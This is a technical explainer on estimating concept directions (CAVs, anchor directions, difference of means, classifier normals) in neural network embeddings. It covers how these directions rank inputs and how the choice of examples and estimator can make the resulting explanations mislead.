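# Concept directions in neural embeddings: how inputs are ranked by projection and where the explanations mislead

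## Embeddings, concept directions and projections

A concept direction is a vector that stands for a human concept, such as "striped" or "has cancer", inside a neural network. Researchers estimate the vector from examples that people have labelled as showing the concept. They then rank other inputs by how far each one points along it and plot the ranking, hoping to see what the network has learned. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) for image classifiers. *A General Framework for Visualizing Embedding Spaces of Neural Survival Analysis Models* (Chen, 2023) introduced anchor directions, which are related vectors for networks that predict how long patients will survive. In both methods the analyst names the concept.

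### Encoders and embeddings

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes a new list on, and an analyst can stop the computation at any layer and read the list off. Chen writes this split as

f(x) = g(φ(x)),

where x is the input, φ is the encoder (all the layers up to the chosen one) and g stands for the layers that remain. The list φ(x) is the embedding of x. It holds d numbers, so it marks a point in a space of d dimensions, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point.

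The value of d varies widely. Chen tried values from 5 to 10 for a model of hospital patients with 14 recorded features. Kim and colleagues flattened whole layers of image classifiers, so a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 500 channels would give an embedding of 98,000 numbers. Other researchers average each channel over the positions instead. "The embedding" of an image may therefore refer to different vectors in different papers.

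Chen defines the embedding space as the distribution of embeddings that real inputs produce, rather than the coordinate system alone, because an embedding is informative only through its position relative to the others.

### Length, dot product and cosine

Suppose an encoder produces two numbers per image, and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) stands for "striped". Three images have the embeddings A = (3, 4), B = (8, 6) and C = (4, −3).

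The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so A has length √(9 + 16) = 5 and v has length 1. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, which for A and v is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths. It depends only on the angle between the vectors and runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

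| Image | Embedding | Length | Dot product with v | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| B | (8, 6) | 10 | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| C | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

An input's projection value is the number that places it along a concept direction. Researchers compute it as either a dot product or a cosine. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) scores embeddings by dot product. Kim and colleagues sort pictures by cosine, and Chen also uses cosine but measures it from the average embedding instead of the origin. The choice can change the order. Of the three images, B ranks as the most striped by dot product and A by cosine.

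### Why directions and not single neurons

Each coordinate of an embedding is the output of one neuron, or of one filter in an image network. Much early work examined what each neuron responds to, which is simpler than studying the geometry of the embedding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects this work with the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that the single neuron is the working unit of the nervous system.

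Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an example that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50, where neuron 1929 responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, attributes polysemantic neurons partly to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

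Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested how well the filters of AlexNet, an early image classifier, could detect 1,189 labelled visual concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For each concept, they compared a single filter with a weighted combination of filters. The combinations did better on average, both at marking the concept's pixels and at telling whether an image contained the concept. For some colours they did up to four times better, which is surprising for such a simple property. In the last convolutional layer, accuracy on the yes-or-no task levelled off at around 50 filters for most kinds of concept and at around 15 for scenes. Fong and Vedaldi scored both methods on images that were not used to set the weights. This matters because a single filter is a combination in which every other weight is zero, so a combination would almost always do at least as well on the images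 used to set its weights.

A weighted combination of neurons is a direction. In the two-number example, ranking by the first neuron alone would put C (4) above A (3), although C has no component along "striped". Chen similarly argues that if patient embeddings fall into clusters, the directions worth examining are those towards the clusters, which need not line up with the axes.

Directions do not remove the difficulty entirely because, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out, a layer with more features than neurons cannot give every feature a direction at right angles to all the rest. For example, three concept directions spaced evenly in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. An image whose embedding lies exactly along one of them has a negative projection on the other two, half the size of its projection on the first, whatever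 the image shows.

### The assumption behind a concept direction

Giving a concept one direction presupposes that the concept shifts embeddings in roughly the same way across inputs. Adding stripes to a shirt and adding stripes to a chair should move the two embeddings along the same line, if not by the same distance. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, state this exactly. For every pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in the concept,

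φ(x′) − φ(x) = αv,

with one fixed vector v for all pairs and a number α that may differ from pair to pair.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions became prominent with word embeddings. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed evidence since then. GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a concept is a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset.

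Sonthalia and colleagues tested the assumption in 46 image encoders and on ten concept changes, such as 2 to 3, clean to dirty and young to old. Each change appeared in several kinds of image. The change from 2 to 3, for example, appeared in handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. Within one kind of image, they paired each embedding of a "2" with a nearby embedding of a "3" and took the difference. They averaged all but one of these differences and computed the cosine between the average and the difference left out. They also compared the average from one kind of image with the differences from another. Random pairs of images gave the chance level.

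Within one kind of image, 99.1% of the tests beat chance, but only 52.2% did across kinds. The across-kinds figure depended heavily on the concept: it was 99.3% for dog → horse but 18.3% for dry → wet. In one vision transformer trained on labelled images, 8 of the 12 comparisons across kinds for 2 → 3 were no better than random. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, all 12 beat chance.

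However, a cosine can beat chance and still be small. In the labelled-image transformer, the average cosine for 2 → 3 within handwritten digits was 0.45, and a difference vector with that cosine has about 80% of its squared length perpendicular to the estimated direction. One of the comparisons CLIP passed, between dots and fingers, had a cosine of 0.11.

Ranking needs less than the full assumption. If stripes move every embedding at least somewhat forward along v, striped images can still land further along v than plain ones, whatever else the stripes do to the embedding. A concept is linearly decodable if a single direction separates inputs that have it from inputs that don't, when tested on inputs used neither to train the network nor to estimate the direction. Sonthalia and colleagues note that a concept can pass this test without shifting embeddings consistently. This matters most when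 a direction is reused on different kinds of inputs. An analyst who estimates a "dirty" direction from pictures of carpets has little reason to rank pictures of swimming pools by it without testing it again.

### Concepts as sets of examples

Kim and colleagues define a concept such as "striped" by a set of examples rather than by a formula. The analyst gathers pictures of striped things (the concept set) and other pictures to contrast them with (the comparison set, usually random images). The concept need not be one of the network's output classes or a label in its training data, and the concept set can be small. To test whether arms mattered to the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. Chen applies the same definition to patients, so a set of records from female patients defines "female".

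This makes the method easy to use, but it also lets anything else the examples have in common enter the direction along with the concept. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) gives the example of a vector labelled "striped" that encodes both "striped" and "red". A direction is entangled with a second concept if it also ranks inputs by that concept. Analysts label a plot's axis with the concept they meant to collect examples of, but the vector may also measure other things.

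How the analyst words the concept can matter just as much. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear classifiers applied to its embeddings identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Someone who had tested only the black and white labels might have concluded that the network kept no clear record of the board. Sharkey and colleagues add that, more generally, the approach can find only concepts that a person has thought of and defined well enough to label.

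### From image classifiers to survival models

Kim and colleagues built on the already common practice of training a linear classifier on a layer's embeddings to see what information they contain. Their classifier separates the concept set from the comparison set, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to the boundary between them. They applied the method to the image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3 and to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. They originally used ranking to check the vectors. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example pictures included suits.

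Chen used concept directions mainly to rank inputs. A survival model outputs a curve for each patient, giving the probability of surviving past each point in time. Most existing tools explain a single output number, and Chen argued that they are hard to apply to a curve. He instead examined the embeddings before the output. An anchor direction runs from the average embedding of a reference sample, called the centre of mass, to the average embedding of a concept set or of a cluster found by an algorithm.

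Researchers are still extending the older method, concept activation vectors (CAVs). *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies CAVs to systems that grade second-language speech. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats a CAV as a random vector, because a different sample of examples would produce a different CAV.

### The procedure, once through

One of Chen's experiments shows all the steps on data with a known answer. The inputs are images of handwritten digits. Another researcher had assigned each image an artificial survival time, with a different average for each digit. The network was trained on the images and times, without the digit labels.

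1. Choose a layer. This fixes the encoder. In his worked example with hospital patients, Chen took the layer just before the last.
2. Collect examples. Chen set aside a quarter of 10,000 test images for estimating directions. The zeros among them formed the concept set for "digit 0".
3. Estimate a direction from the embeddings of those examples.
4. Project held-out inputs. Each of the remaining 7,500 images received a projection value along the "digit 0" direction.
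5. Plot. Chen grouped the images into bins by projection value and displayed ten random images from each bin.

The images with high values tended to be zeros, sevens and nines. Those are the three digits with the longest average survival times.

### Ranking, encoding and use

Readers may draw three conclusions from a plot like this, each of which needs separate evidence: the direction ranks inputs by the concept, the network encodes the concept, and the network uses the concept to produce its output.

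Testing whether the direction ranks inputs by the concept requires held-out inputs with known labels. Chen's "digit 0" direction ranks inputs by the concept only partly. Sevens and nines rank high alongside the zeros, so the direction tracks long survival at least as much as the shape of the digit.

An embedding encodes a concept if it contains information about that concept, regardless of which direction an analyst has estimated. A direction that separates the concept well on held-out inputs is good evidence that the embedding contains this information. Failure to find such a direction is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the concept may lie on a circle, as the days of the week do, or follow different directions in different kinds of image. The concept may also be easier to find in another layer, or with different labels, as in the Othello network.

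A concept that the network encodes clearly may still have no effect on its output. If the remaining layers in the two-number example compute four times the first coordinate minus three times the second, the output for image A is 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0. Moving A one unit along "striped" gives (3.6, 4.8), and the output is still 0. The direction can rank striped images perfectly even though moving along it does not change this output. The same thing happens in trained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

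Kim and colleagues defined two further quantities to assess whether a model uses a concept. Sensitivity is the rate at which an output changes as an embedding moves along the concept direction. The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which that sensitivity is positive. Neither can be determined from a projection plot, which involves only the encoder and the direction. Chen claims only that his plots show associations, and he writes that the framework is not designed to explain how a model makes its predictions.

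## Estimating a direction from labelled examples

To estimate a concept direction, an analyst passes the concept set and the comparison set through the encoder and computes one vector from the two groups of embeddings. The analyst either trains a linear classifier to separate the groups or subtracts one group's average embedding from the other's. Given the same examples, the two methods can produce directions 30 or 40 degrees apart, and they suit different uses.

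In the formulas below, m₁ is the mean embedding of the n₁ examples in the concept set, and m₀ is the mean embedding of the n₀ examples in the comparison set.

### The normal of a linear classifier

A linear classifier gives each input the score w · φ(x) + b, where w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a single number. It classifies inputs with positive scores as showing the concept. Inputs that score zero form the boundary. Kim and colleagues use w, the vector perpendicular to this boundary (its "normal"), as the CAV.

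Training sets w and b. Give each concept example the label t = 1 and each comparison example the label t = −1, and let n be the total number of examples. A support vector machine (SVM), the usual choice for CAVs, minimises

(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − t(w · φ(x) + b)) + λ‖w‖.

The sum penalises every example that lies on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the right side by too small a margin. The last term keeps the weights small, and λ controls how strongly. Logistic regression instead converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and finds the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. Both methods fit w to separate the groups as well as possible, so it need not point from one group's mean to the other's.

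The comparison set can also consist of other concepts. To isolate "striped", Kim and colleagues suggest training against pictures of dotted and meshed textures, which gives a "relative" CAV. Projecting a picture onto it shows whether the picture is closer to striped than to the alternatives. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) also contrasts two concepts, but fits a vector to the lines joining pairs of embeddings on either side of the boundary between the concepts.

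### Subtracting means

The simplest estimator is the difference of means,

v = m₁ − m₀.

It needs no training and has no settings to tune. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build CAVs from automatically segmented parts of images, and cites Martin and Weller, who found the method more robust to perturbations than classifier-based vectors.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, arrive at the same vector by another route, which they adapted from brain imaging. A classifier predicts the label from the embedding. They reverse this and predict the embedding from the label. For each coordinate of the embedding, they fit a straight line that gives its value as a function of t, and the slopes of these lines form the "pattern-based CAV":

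v = cov(φ(x), t) / var(t).

With the labels 1 and 0, each line passes through the averages of the two groups, m₁ and m₀, so its slope is m₁ − m₀. If a share q of the examples shows the concept, the covariance is q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) and the variance of the labels is q(1 − q), and dividing the first by the second gives the same slope. Labels of 1 and −1 halve the length of the vector but leave its direction unchanged.

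Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtract the mean of all the examples together:

v = m₁ − (n₁m₁ + n₀m₀)/(n₁ + n₀) = [n₀/(n₁ + n₀)] (m₁ − m₀).

The vector is then rescaled to length 1. *α-TCAV* lists FastCAV and the pattern-based CAV as separate methods, but the formula shows that their vectors differ only in length, for any set sizes and any distribution of embeddings, so experiments on the direction of one also apply to the other.

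### Anchor directions

Chen subtracts the centre of mass c, the mean embedding of a reference sample:

μ = m₁ − c.

Suppose that a share p of the reference sample has the concept, and that the concept set is representative of those inputs. Let m₀ be the mean of the inputs in the reference sample that lack the concept. Then c = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀, and

μ = m₁ − pm₁ − (1 − p)m₀ = (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

The anchor direction and the difference of means point the same way. If half the patients in the sample are female, the anchor direction for "female" is half as long as the difference between the female and male means. This difference in length doesn't affect Chen's projection values, because they are cosines.

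This result depends on the concept set being representative. Suppose that it comes from a second hospital, where different equipment shifts every embedding by a vector s. The mean of the concept set is then m₁ + s, and the anchor direction becomes

μ = (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) + s.

If m₁ − m₀ = (2, 0), s = (0, 1) and half the reference sample has the concept, the anchor direction is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away from m₁ − m₀. If 90% of the sample has the concept, the anchor direction is (0.2, 1), which is 79 degrees away and mostly measures which hospital a record came from. The more common the concept is in the reference sample, the more the difference between hospitals, s, affects the direction. Analysts can avoid this problem by taking a comparison set from the second hospital too, because both means then contain s and the subtraction removes it.

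| Estimator | Formula | Relation to the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | m₁ − m₀ | — |
| Pattern-based CAV | cov(φ(x), t) / var(t) | Identical with labels 1 and 0 |
| FastCAV | m₁ − mean of both sets | Same direction |
| Anchor direction | m₁ − c | Same direction if the concept set is representative |
| Classifier normal | w, from training | Direction may differ |

### Clusters in place of concepts

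Chen also estimates anchor directions when the analyst has no concept in mind. A clustering algorithm divides the embeddings of the reference sample into k groups, and each group takes the place of a concept set:

μⱼ = (mean embedding of cluster j) − c.

The algorithm uses only the embeddings, not the survival times. Because every cluster is part of the reference sample, the relation above holds exactly. If cluster j contains a share pⱼ of the sample, its anchor direction is (1 − pⱼ) times the difference between its mean and the mean of the rest of the sample. The anchor directions sum to zero when weighted by the clusters' shares, so with two clusters they point in opposite directions, and a plot along one is the mirror image of a plot along the other.

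Many clustering algorithms require the analyst to set the number of clusters. Chen chooses it by using the survival data that he withheld from the algorithm:

1. Cluster the embeddings several times, with different values of k.
2. For each k, compare every pair of clusters with the log-rank test, which assesses whether two groups differ in survival. This gives k(k − 1)/2 p-values.
3. Plot the p-values against k and choose a value of k before they become large.

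For the hospital patients, the p-values rose sharply after k = 5, so Chen used five clusters. When there are many clusters, he suggests ranking their anchor directions by estimated survival time and examining only some, such as those with the longest and shortest times.

Chen calls the rule for choosing k a heuristic that works well in practice but has no theoretical justification. One weakness is that a p-value depends on the number of patients as well as on how much their survival differs. Chen had about 665 patients for this step, so five clusters would average 133 patients each and ten would average 67. Smaller clusters tend to produce larger p-values even when survival differs by the same amount, so the rule may stop at five partly because the sample is small.

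### Why a classifier can point elsewhere

A two-dimensional example shows how a classifier's normal can differ from the difference of means. Suppose that embeddings of inputs with the concept are centred on (1, 0) and those of inputs without it on (−1, 0). Both groups are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.8 between them, so noise that raises the first coordinate usually raises the second. The second coordinate averages 0 in both groups, so on its own it doesn't distinguish them.

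The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along (1, 0). For normally distributed groups that share a covariance matrix Σ, the best direction for telling them apart is Fisher's linear discriminant,

w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀),

and logistic regression approaches it as the number of examples grows. In this example, Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Its inverse has 1/0.36 on the diagonal and −0.8/0.36 elsewhere. Multiplying the inverse by (2, 0) gives (2, −1.6)/0.36, which points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the difference of means.

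The classifier gives weight to the second coordinate because doing so helps cancel noise in the first. Consider an input without the concept whose embedding is (0.5, 1.5). Its first coordinate alone would put it on the concept side, but its high second coordinate suggests that noise has raised both. The classifier's score is 0.5 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.7, which correctly puts the input on the side without the concept.

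The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how much this improves the ranking. It is the probability that a random input with the concept ranks above a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For normal distributions with equal spread,

AUC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the distance between the two groups' average scores, and the standard deviation is the spread of scores within a group. The gap is 2 for both directions. Along (1, 0) the standard deviation is 1, which gives an AUC of 0.92. Along (1, −0.8) the variance is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6 and the AUC is 0.99.

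The classifier keeps this advantage only while the noise stays correlated in the same way. If an analyst applies both directions to new inputs with the same means but a different correlation, the order reverses:

| Correlation in the new inputs | AUC along (1, 0) | AUC along (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| −0.8 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The classifier's direction also misrepresents how the concept changes embeddings. On average, gaining the concept moves an embedding by (2, 0), which doesn't change the second coordinate, but moving along the classifier's direction, (1, −0.8), lowers it. If the second coordinate measures brightness and two pictures have the same first coordinate, the darker picture ranks higher on an axis labelled with the concept, even though the concept has no effect on brightness.

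The same error can make a network appear to use a concept that does not affect its output. Suppose the output is minus the second coordinate. Adding the concept does not change this output on average, and the sensitivity along (1, 0) is 0. But along (1, −0.8), the sensitivity is positive for every input, so the TCAV score is 1.

Differences in scale between coordinates can also make the two estimators give different directions. If the means differ by (1, 1) and the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in both coordinates, both estimators point along (1, 1). Multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 changes the difference of means to (10, 1). The classifier's weights become proportional to (0.1, 1), because a tenth of the original weight on the first coordinate now contributes the same amount to the score. The two directions are then 79 degrees apart.

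Pahde and colleagues prove this inverse scaling for logistic regression without a penalty on the weights and present it as an argument for the pattern-based CAV. The difference of means describes the rescaled embeddings correctly, but it ranks inputs less well than before the rescaling. Scores along (10, 1) depend almost entirely on the first coordinate, so the AUC falls from 0.84 to 0.76, while the classifier's ranking does not change.

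### Tests against a known direction

To find out which estimator is closer to the truth in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts whose effect on the embeddings they could measure. They created three datasets:

- photographs of skin lesions, with a timestamp added to 1% of the melanoma pictures
- X-rays of children's hands, with the brightness raised in 20% of the images from one age group
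- computer-generated birds in ten classes, each defined by a single body part, such as the wings or the beak, while the other parts varied at random.

They then made pairs of images that differed only in the concept. They subtracted one embedding from the other to get the true shift for each pair, and averaged the cosine between these shifts and the estimated direction. In the image classifier VGG16, the pattern-based CAV had a higher average cosine than the SVM's normal in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The SVM's normal was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the coordinates before training brought the SVM's normal closer to the true shift, but not as close as the pattern-based CAV.

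The bird images also allowed a test of TCAV scores. Each class has only one identifying body part, so a network that classifies the birds correctly must use that part, and the part's TCAV score should be far from the neutral value of 0.5. With pattern-based CAVs, the scores for the networks VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 were as far from 0.5 as possible. Classifier-based CAVs gave less extreme scores and so understated how much these two networks relied on the identifying part. For ResNet18, all the estimators gave the most extreme score.

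Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to train networks not to rely on the timestamp. They continued training with a penalty on the squared sensitivity along the estimated direction. They then used an attribution method, which divides a prediction among the image's pixels, to measure the timestamp's share. In VGG16, the share fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern-based CAV, and to 0.54 with the best classifier-based vector. It changed little in the other networks, falling from 0.30 to 0.28 in ResNet18 and from 0.55 to 0.52 in EfficientNet-B0.

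In ResNet18, correction with the pattern-based CAV raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 0.54 to 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the best classifier-based vector. However, it lowered accuracy on images without timestamps from 0.84 to 0.76, while the classifier-based vectors kept it at 0.82 or higher. Evidently, a direction that matches the concept's effect more closely can still overlap with information the network needs.

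These datasets favour the difference of means in one respect, because the researchers inserted each concept without changing anything else in the image. Subtracting the means cancels properties that are equally common in both sets. In ordinary photographs, some properties besides the concept are also more common in the concept set, and these remain in the difference.

### How much the estimators differ in practice

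Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with SVMs in eight large image classifiers, using 48 textures and patterns as concepts. They estimated each vector from 60 pictures of the concept and 60 random pictures, and repeated the estimate with 30 different random sets. They measured accuracy on separate pictures.

In the layer before the output, FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than the SVM. For ResNet50, it took 0.3 seconds per vector, compared with 13.8 for the SVM. Accuracy was nearly the same. Averaged over layers and concepts, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for FastCAV and from 0.81 to 0.93 for the SVM, and FastCAV was slightly more accurate in six of the seven networks for which both methods finished. On chest X-rays, with medical concepts such as pleural fluid, accuracy was 0.72 for FastCAV and 0.71 for the SVM.

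The two methods' vectors had an average cosine of 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the network. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe these directions as similar, and they are for a space with 100,000 dimensions or more, where two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. They are still 26 to 36 degrees apart, not much less than the 39 degrees in the worked example. Changing the random pictures mattered more than changing the method, since two SVM vectors for the same concept, trained against different sets of random pictures, had an average cosine of only 0.22 to 0.45.

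The SVM did not rank better, even though the worked example suggests it should. In that example, the analyst knows the covariance. In ResNet50's last convolutional layer, however, the covariance matrix has about five billion distinct entries, which 120 pictures cannot determine. When Schmalwasser and colleagues applied Fisher's discriminant in full, it was less accurate than FastCAV in seven of the eight networks. In one of those seven, its accuracy was only 0.63, compared with 0.97 for FastCAV.

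An SVM finds a boundary without explicitly estimating the covariance. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples on the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary. With so few examples in so many dimensions, most of them are support vectors, so the SVM draws on most of the data, much as an average does. In the layer before the output, support vectors made up 52% to 88% of the concept pictures and 79% to nearly 100% of the random ones.

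These comparisons include some large failures that the averages don't show. In one layer of a vision transformer, the SVM identified a concept with 95% accuracy, while FastCAV managed 55%, barely above chance. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points in 2.8% of cases, and FastCAV was the better method in nearly two-thirds of those. Schmalwasser and colleagues think that FastCAV fails when the two means are close together compared with the spread of the embeddings. The same happens in the worked example when the means are (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) and the correlation is 0.99. The AUC is then 0.56 along the difference of means and 0.84 along the optimal direction.

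The accuracy figures for both methods also have a weakness. For training and testing alike, the concept pictures came from Broden, a dataset of labelled visual concepts, and the random pictures came from ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. Any consistent difference between the datasets could help a vector separate the two sets of pictures, whether or not the vector captures the texture.

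### Detecting concepts in language models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison on text. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the language model Gemma-2-2B and two in the larger Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. Another language model wrote the texts that contained the concept. The test set had about 72 texts per concept, including deliberately difficult ones that used a related word in a different sense.

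A language model computes an embedding for every token (a word or part of a word). For the difference of means, Wu and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in each group of texts and subtracted one average from the other. For the classifier, they trained a logistic regression on individual tokens. They scored each token by its dot product with the resulting vector and combined the scores into one number per text. In one place, *AxBench* describes this last step as taking the maximum, and in another as taking the average.

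The difference of means reached an average AUC of 0.942 and the classifier 0.940, a difference that is not statistically significant. Neither method was consistently better. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference of means led 0.955 to 0.933 at layer 20, and the classifier led 0.942 to 0.921 at layer 31.

This near-tie is weaker evidence than the 500 concepts might suggest, because many of the texts were easy to classify. A method that only counted words, without the language model's embeddings, reached 0.914, which left little room for a better direction to score higher. The comparison still rules out some alternatives, such as the first principal component of the concept texts' embeddings (the direction in which they varied most). It reached only 0.652, so the contrast with texts that lack the concept matters.

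When Wu and colleagues used the vectors to change what the models wrote, the difference of means scored 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the classifier scored 0.098. Two directions can therefore detect a concept equally well but have different effects when embeddings move along them.

### Choosing an estimator

A classifier is the natural first choice for detecting whether an input shows a concept when there are many examples and new inputs will resemble them. Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend classifier-based vectors for detection. With only a few dozen examples per concept, the evidence gives no general reason to expect a classifier to rank inputs better. Either method can fail badly on a particular concept and layer, so the analyst should compute both and compare their AUCs on held-out inputs.

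The difference of means is the better default for showing how embeddings change with a concept, or for calculating sensitivities and TCAV scores. It estimates the average shift directly, and random variation unrelated to the concept cancels out as the sample grows. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) compared three estimators and found that the variance of the difference of means came closest to being inversely proportional to the number of examples. The pattern-based CAV and FastCAV give the same direction, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

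Chen's anchor direction is equally suitable if the concept set and the reference sample come from the same source. If they do not, the analyst should subtract the mean of a comparison set drawn from the concept set's source. Clusters are useful for exploring a dataset before anyone has named a concept, but someone must then work out what the members of each cluster have in common.

The angle between the classifier's normal and the difference of means is also worth reporting with a projection plot. If the angle is large, the classifier may be using coordinates that the concept does not affect, and an input may rank high partly because of those coordinates.

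## How the choice and number of examples change the direction

Every estimator described so far compares two sets of examples, and the resulting direction depends on both. The comparison set determines which properties the direction measures. Using fewer examples makes the direction noisier, and with a few dozen examples in a large embedding space, most of it can be noise.

### Random inputs, inputs without the concept, and rival concepts

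Suppose an encoder produces three numbers per picture, which measure how striped it is, how dotted it is, and how close the camera was. An analyst collects close-ups of striped fabric as the concept set, and their mean embedding is (2, 0, 3). The difference of means then depends on what the analyst compares them with:

| Comparison set | Mean embedding | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 3) |
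| Close-ups of plain fabric | (0, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Close-ups of dotted fabric | (0, 2, 3) | (2, −2, 0) |

The three directions rank new pictures differently. The last three columns give each picture's dot product with the direction from that comparison:

| New picture | Embedding | Random | Plain | Dotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant zebra | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Close-up of a plain wall | (0, 0, 3) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
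| Close-up of dotted fabric | (0, 2, 3) | 9 | 0 | −4 |
| Distant scarf with stripes and dots | (2, 2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Random inputs are the easiest comparison set to collect. Researchers who work with language models often use a similar baseline. For example, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the mean embedding of 100 baseline words from the embedding of the word of interest. A direction found this way captures everything that sets the concept examples apart from an average input, including features other than the concept itself. In the table, a plain wall ranks above a zebra because the striped example pictures were also close-ups.

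This problem comes from the concept set as much as from the random pictures. If the striped pictures were typical of all striped pictures in the random collection, the first two comparisons would give the same direction, by the same algebra as for anchor directions. Inputs without the concept are useful when they match the concept set in other respects, as the plain fabric does here. Collecting them takes more work, because someone must check that the concept is absent and that the other properties match.

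Using examples of a rival concept as the negatives, instead of random pictures, gives a relative CAV. Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs because related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs. Much of what separates either from random pictures is presumably the hair itself, so subtracting one mean from the other leaves the difference in colour. But a relative direction doesn't separate inputs that show both concepts from inputs that show neither. For example, the scarf with both patterns and the plain wall both score 0.

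Using opposites as comparison examples causes a similar difficulty. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which estimates concept directions in language models, notes that for some concepts its comparison passages express the opposite of the concept instead of leaving it out. If an analyst compares passages about trust with passages about distrust, both sets are about trust, and a passage on an unrelated subject may fall between them along the resulting direction. A classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the direction distinguishes trust from distrust or passages about trust from passages about other subjects.

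The same work found that about 72% of its example pairs for one concept, exfiltration, had swapped labels, and corrected them. If a share r of the pairs has swapped labels, the expected difference of means is (1 − 2r)(m₁ − m₀). At r = 0.72 the factor is −0.44, so the uncorrected direction would have pointed away from the concept. Reading some of the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked inputs is an easy way to catch this error.

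Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concept Activation Vectors* that CAVs can depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of comparison inputs. As a worst case, they designed an attack that alters a CAV to push the sensitivities of selected classes towards whichever sign the attacker wants. An analyst therefore needs to report the comparison set along with the concept, since "striped, compared with plain fabric" describes an axis more accurately than "striped".

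### The same concept from two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the source of the examples matters. They used the same method and the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, to estimate concept vectors from two collections with labelled objects, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures).

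They compared the vectors for 32 concepts. On held-out pictures, the vectors from ADE20k had a mean AUC of 0.92 and those from Pascal 0.88. Yet the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. Five of the concepts, which the researchers picked at random, show the range:

| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine between the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.267 |
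| Box | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.086 |
| Pole | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.059 |
| Bag | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.006 |
| Rock | 0.93 | 0.83 | −0.024 |

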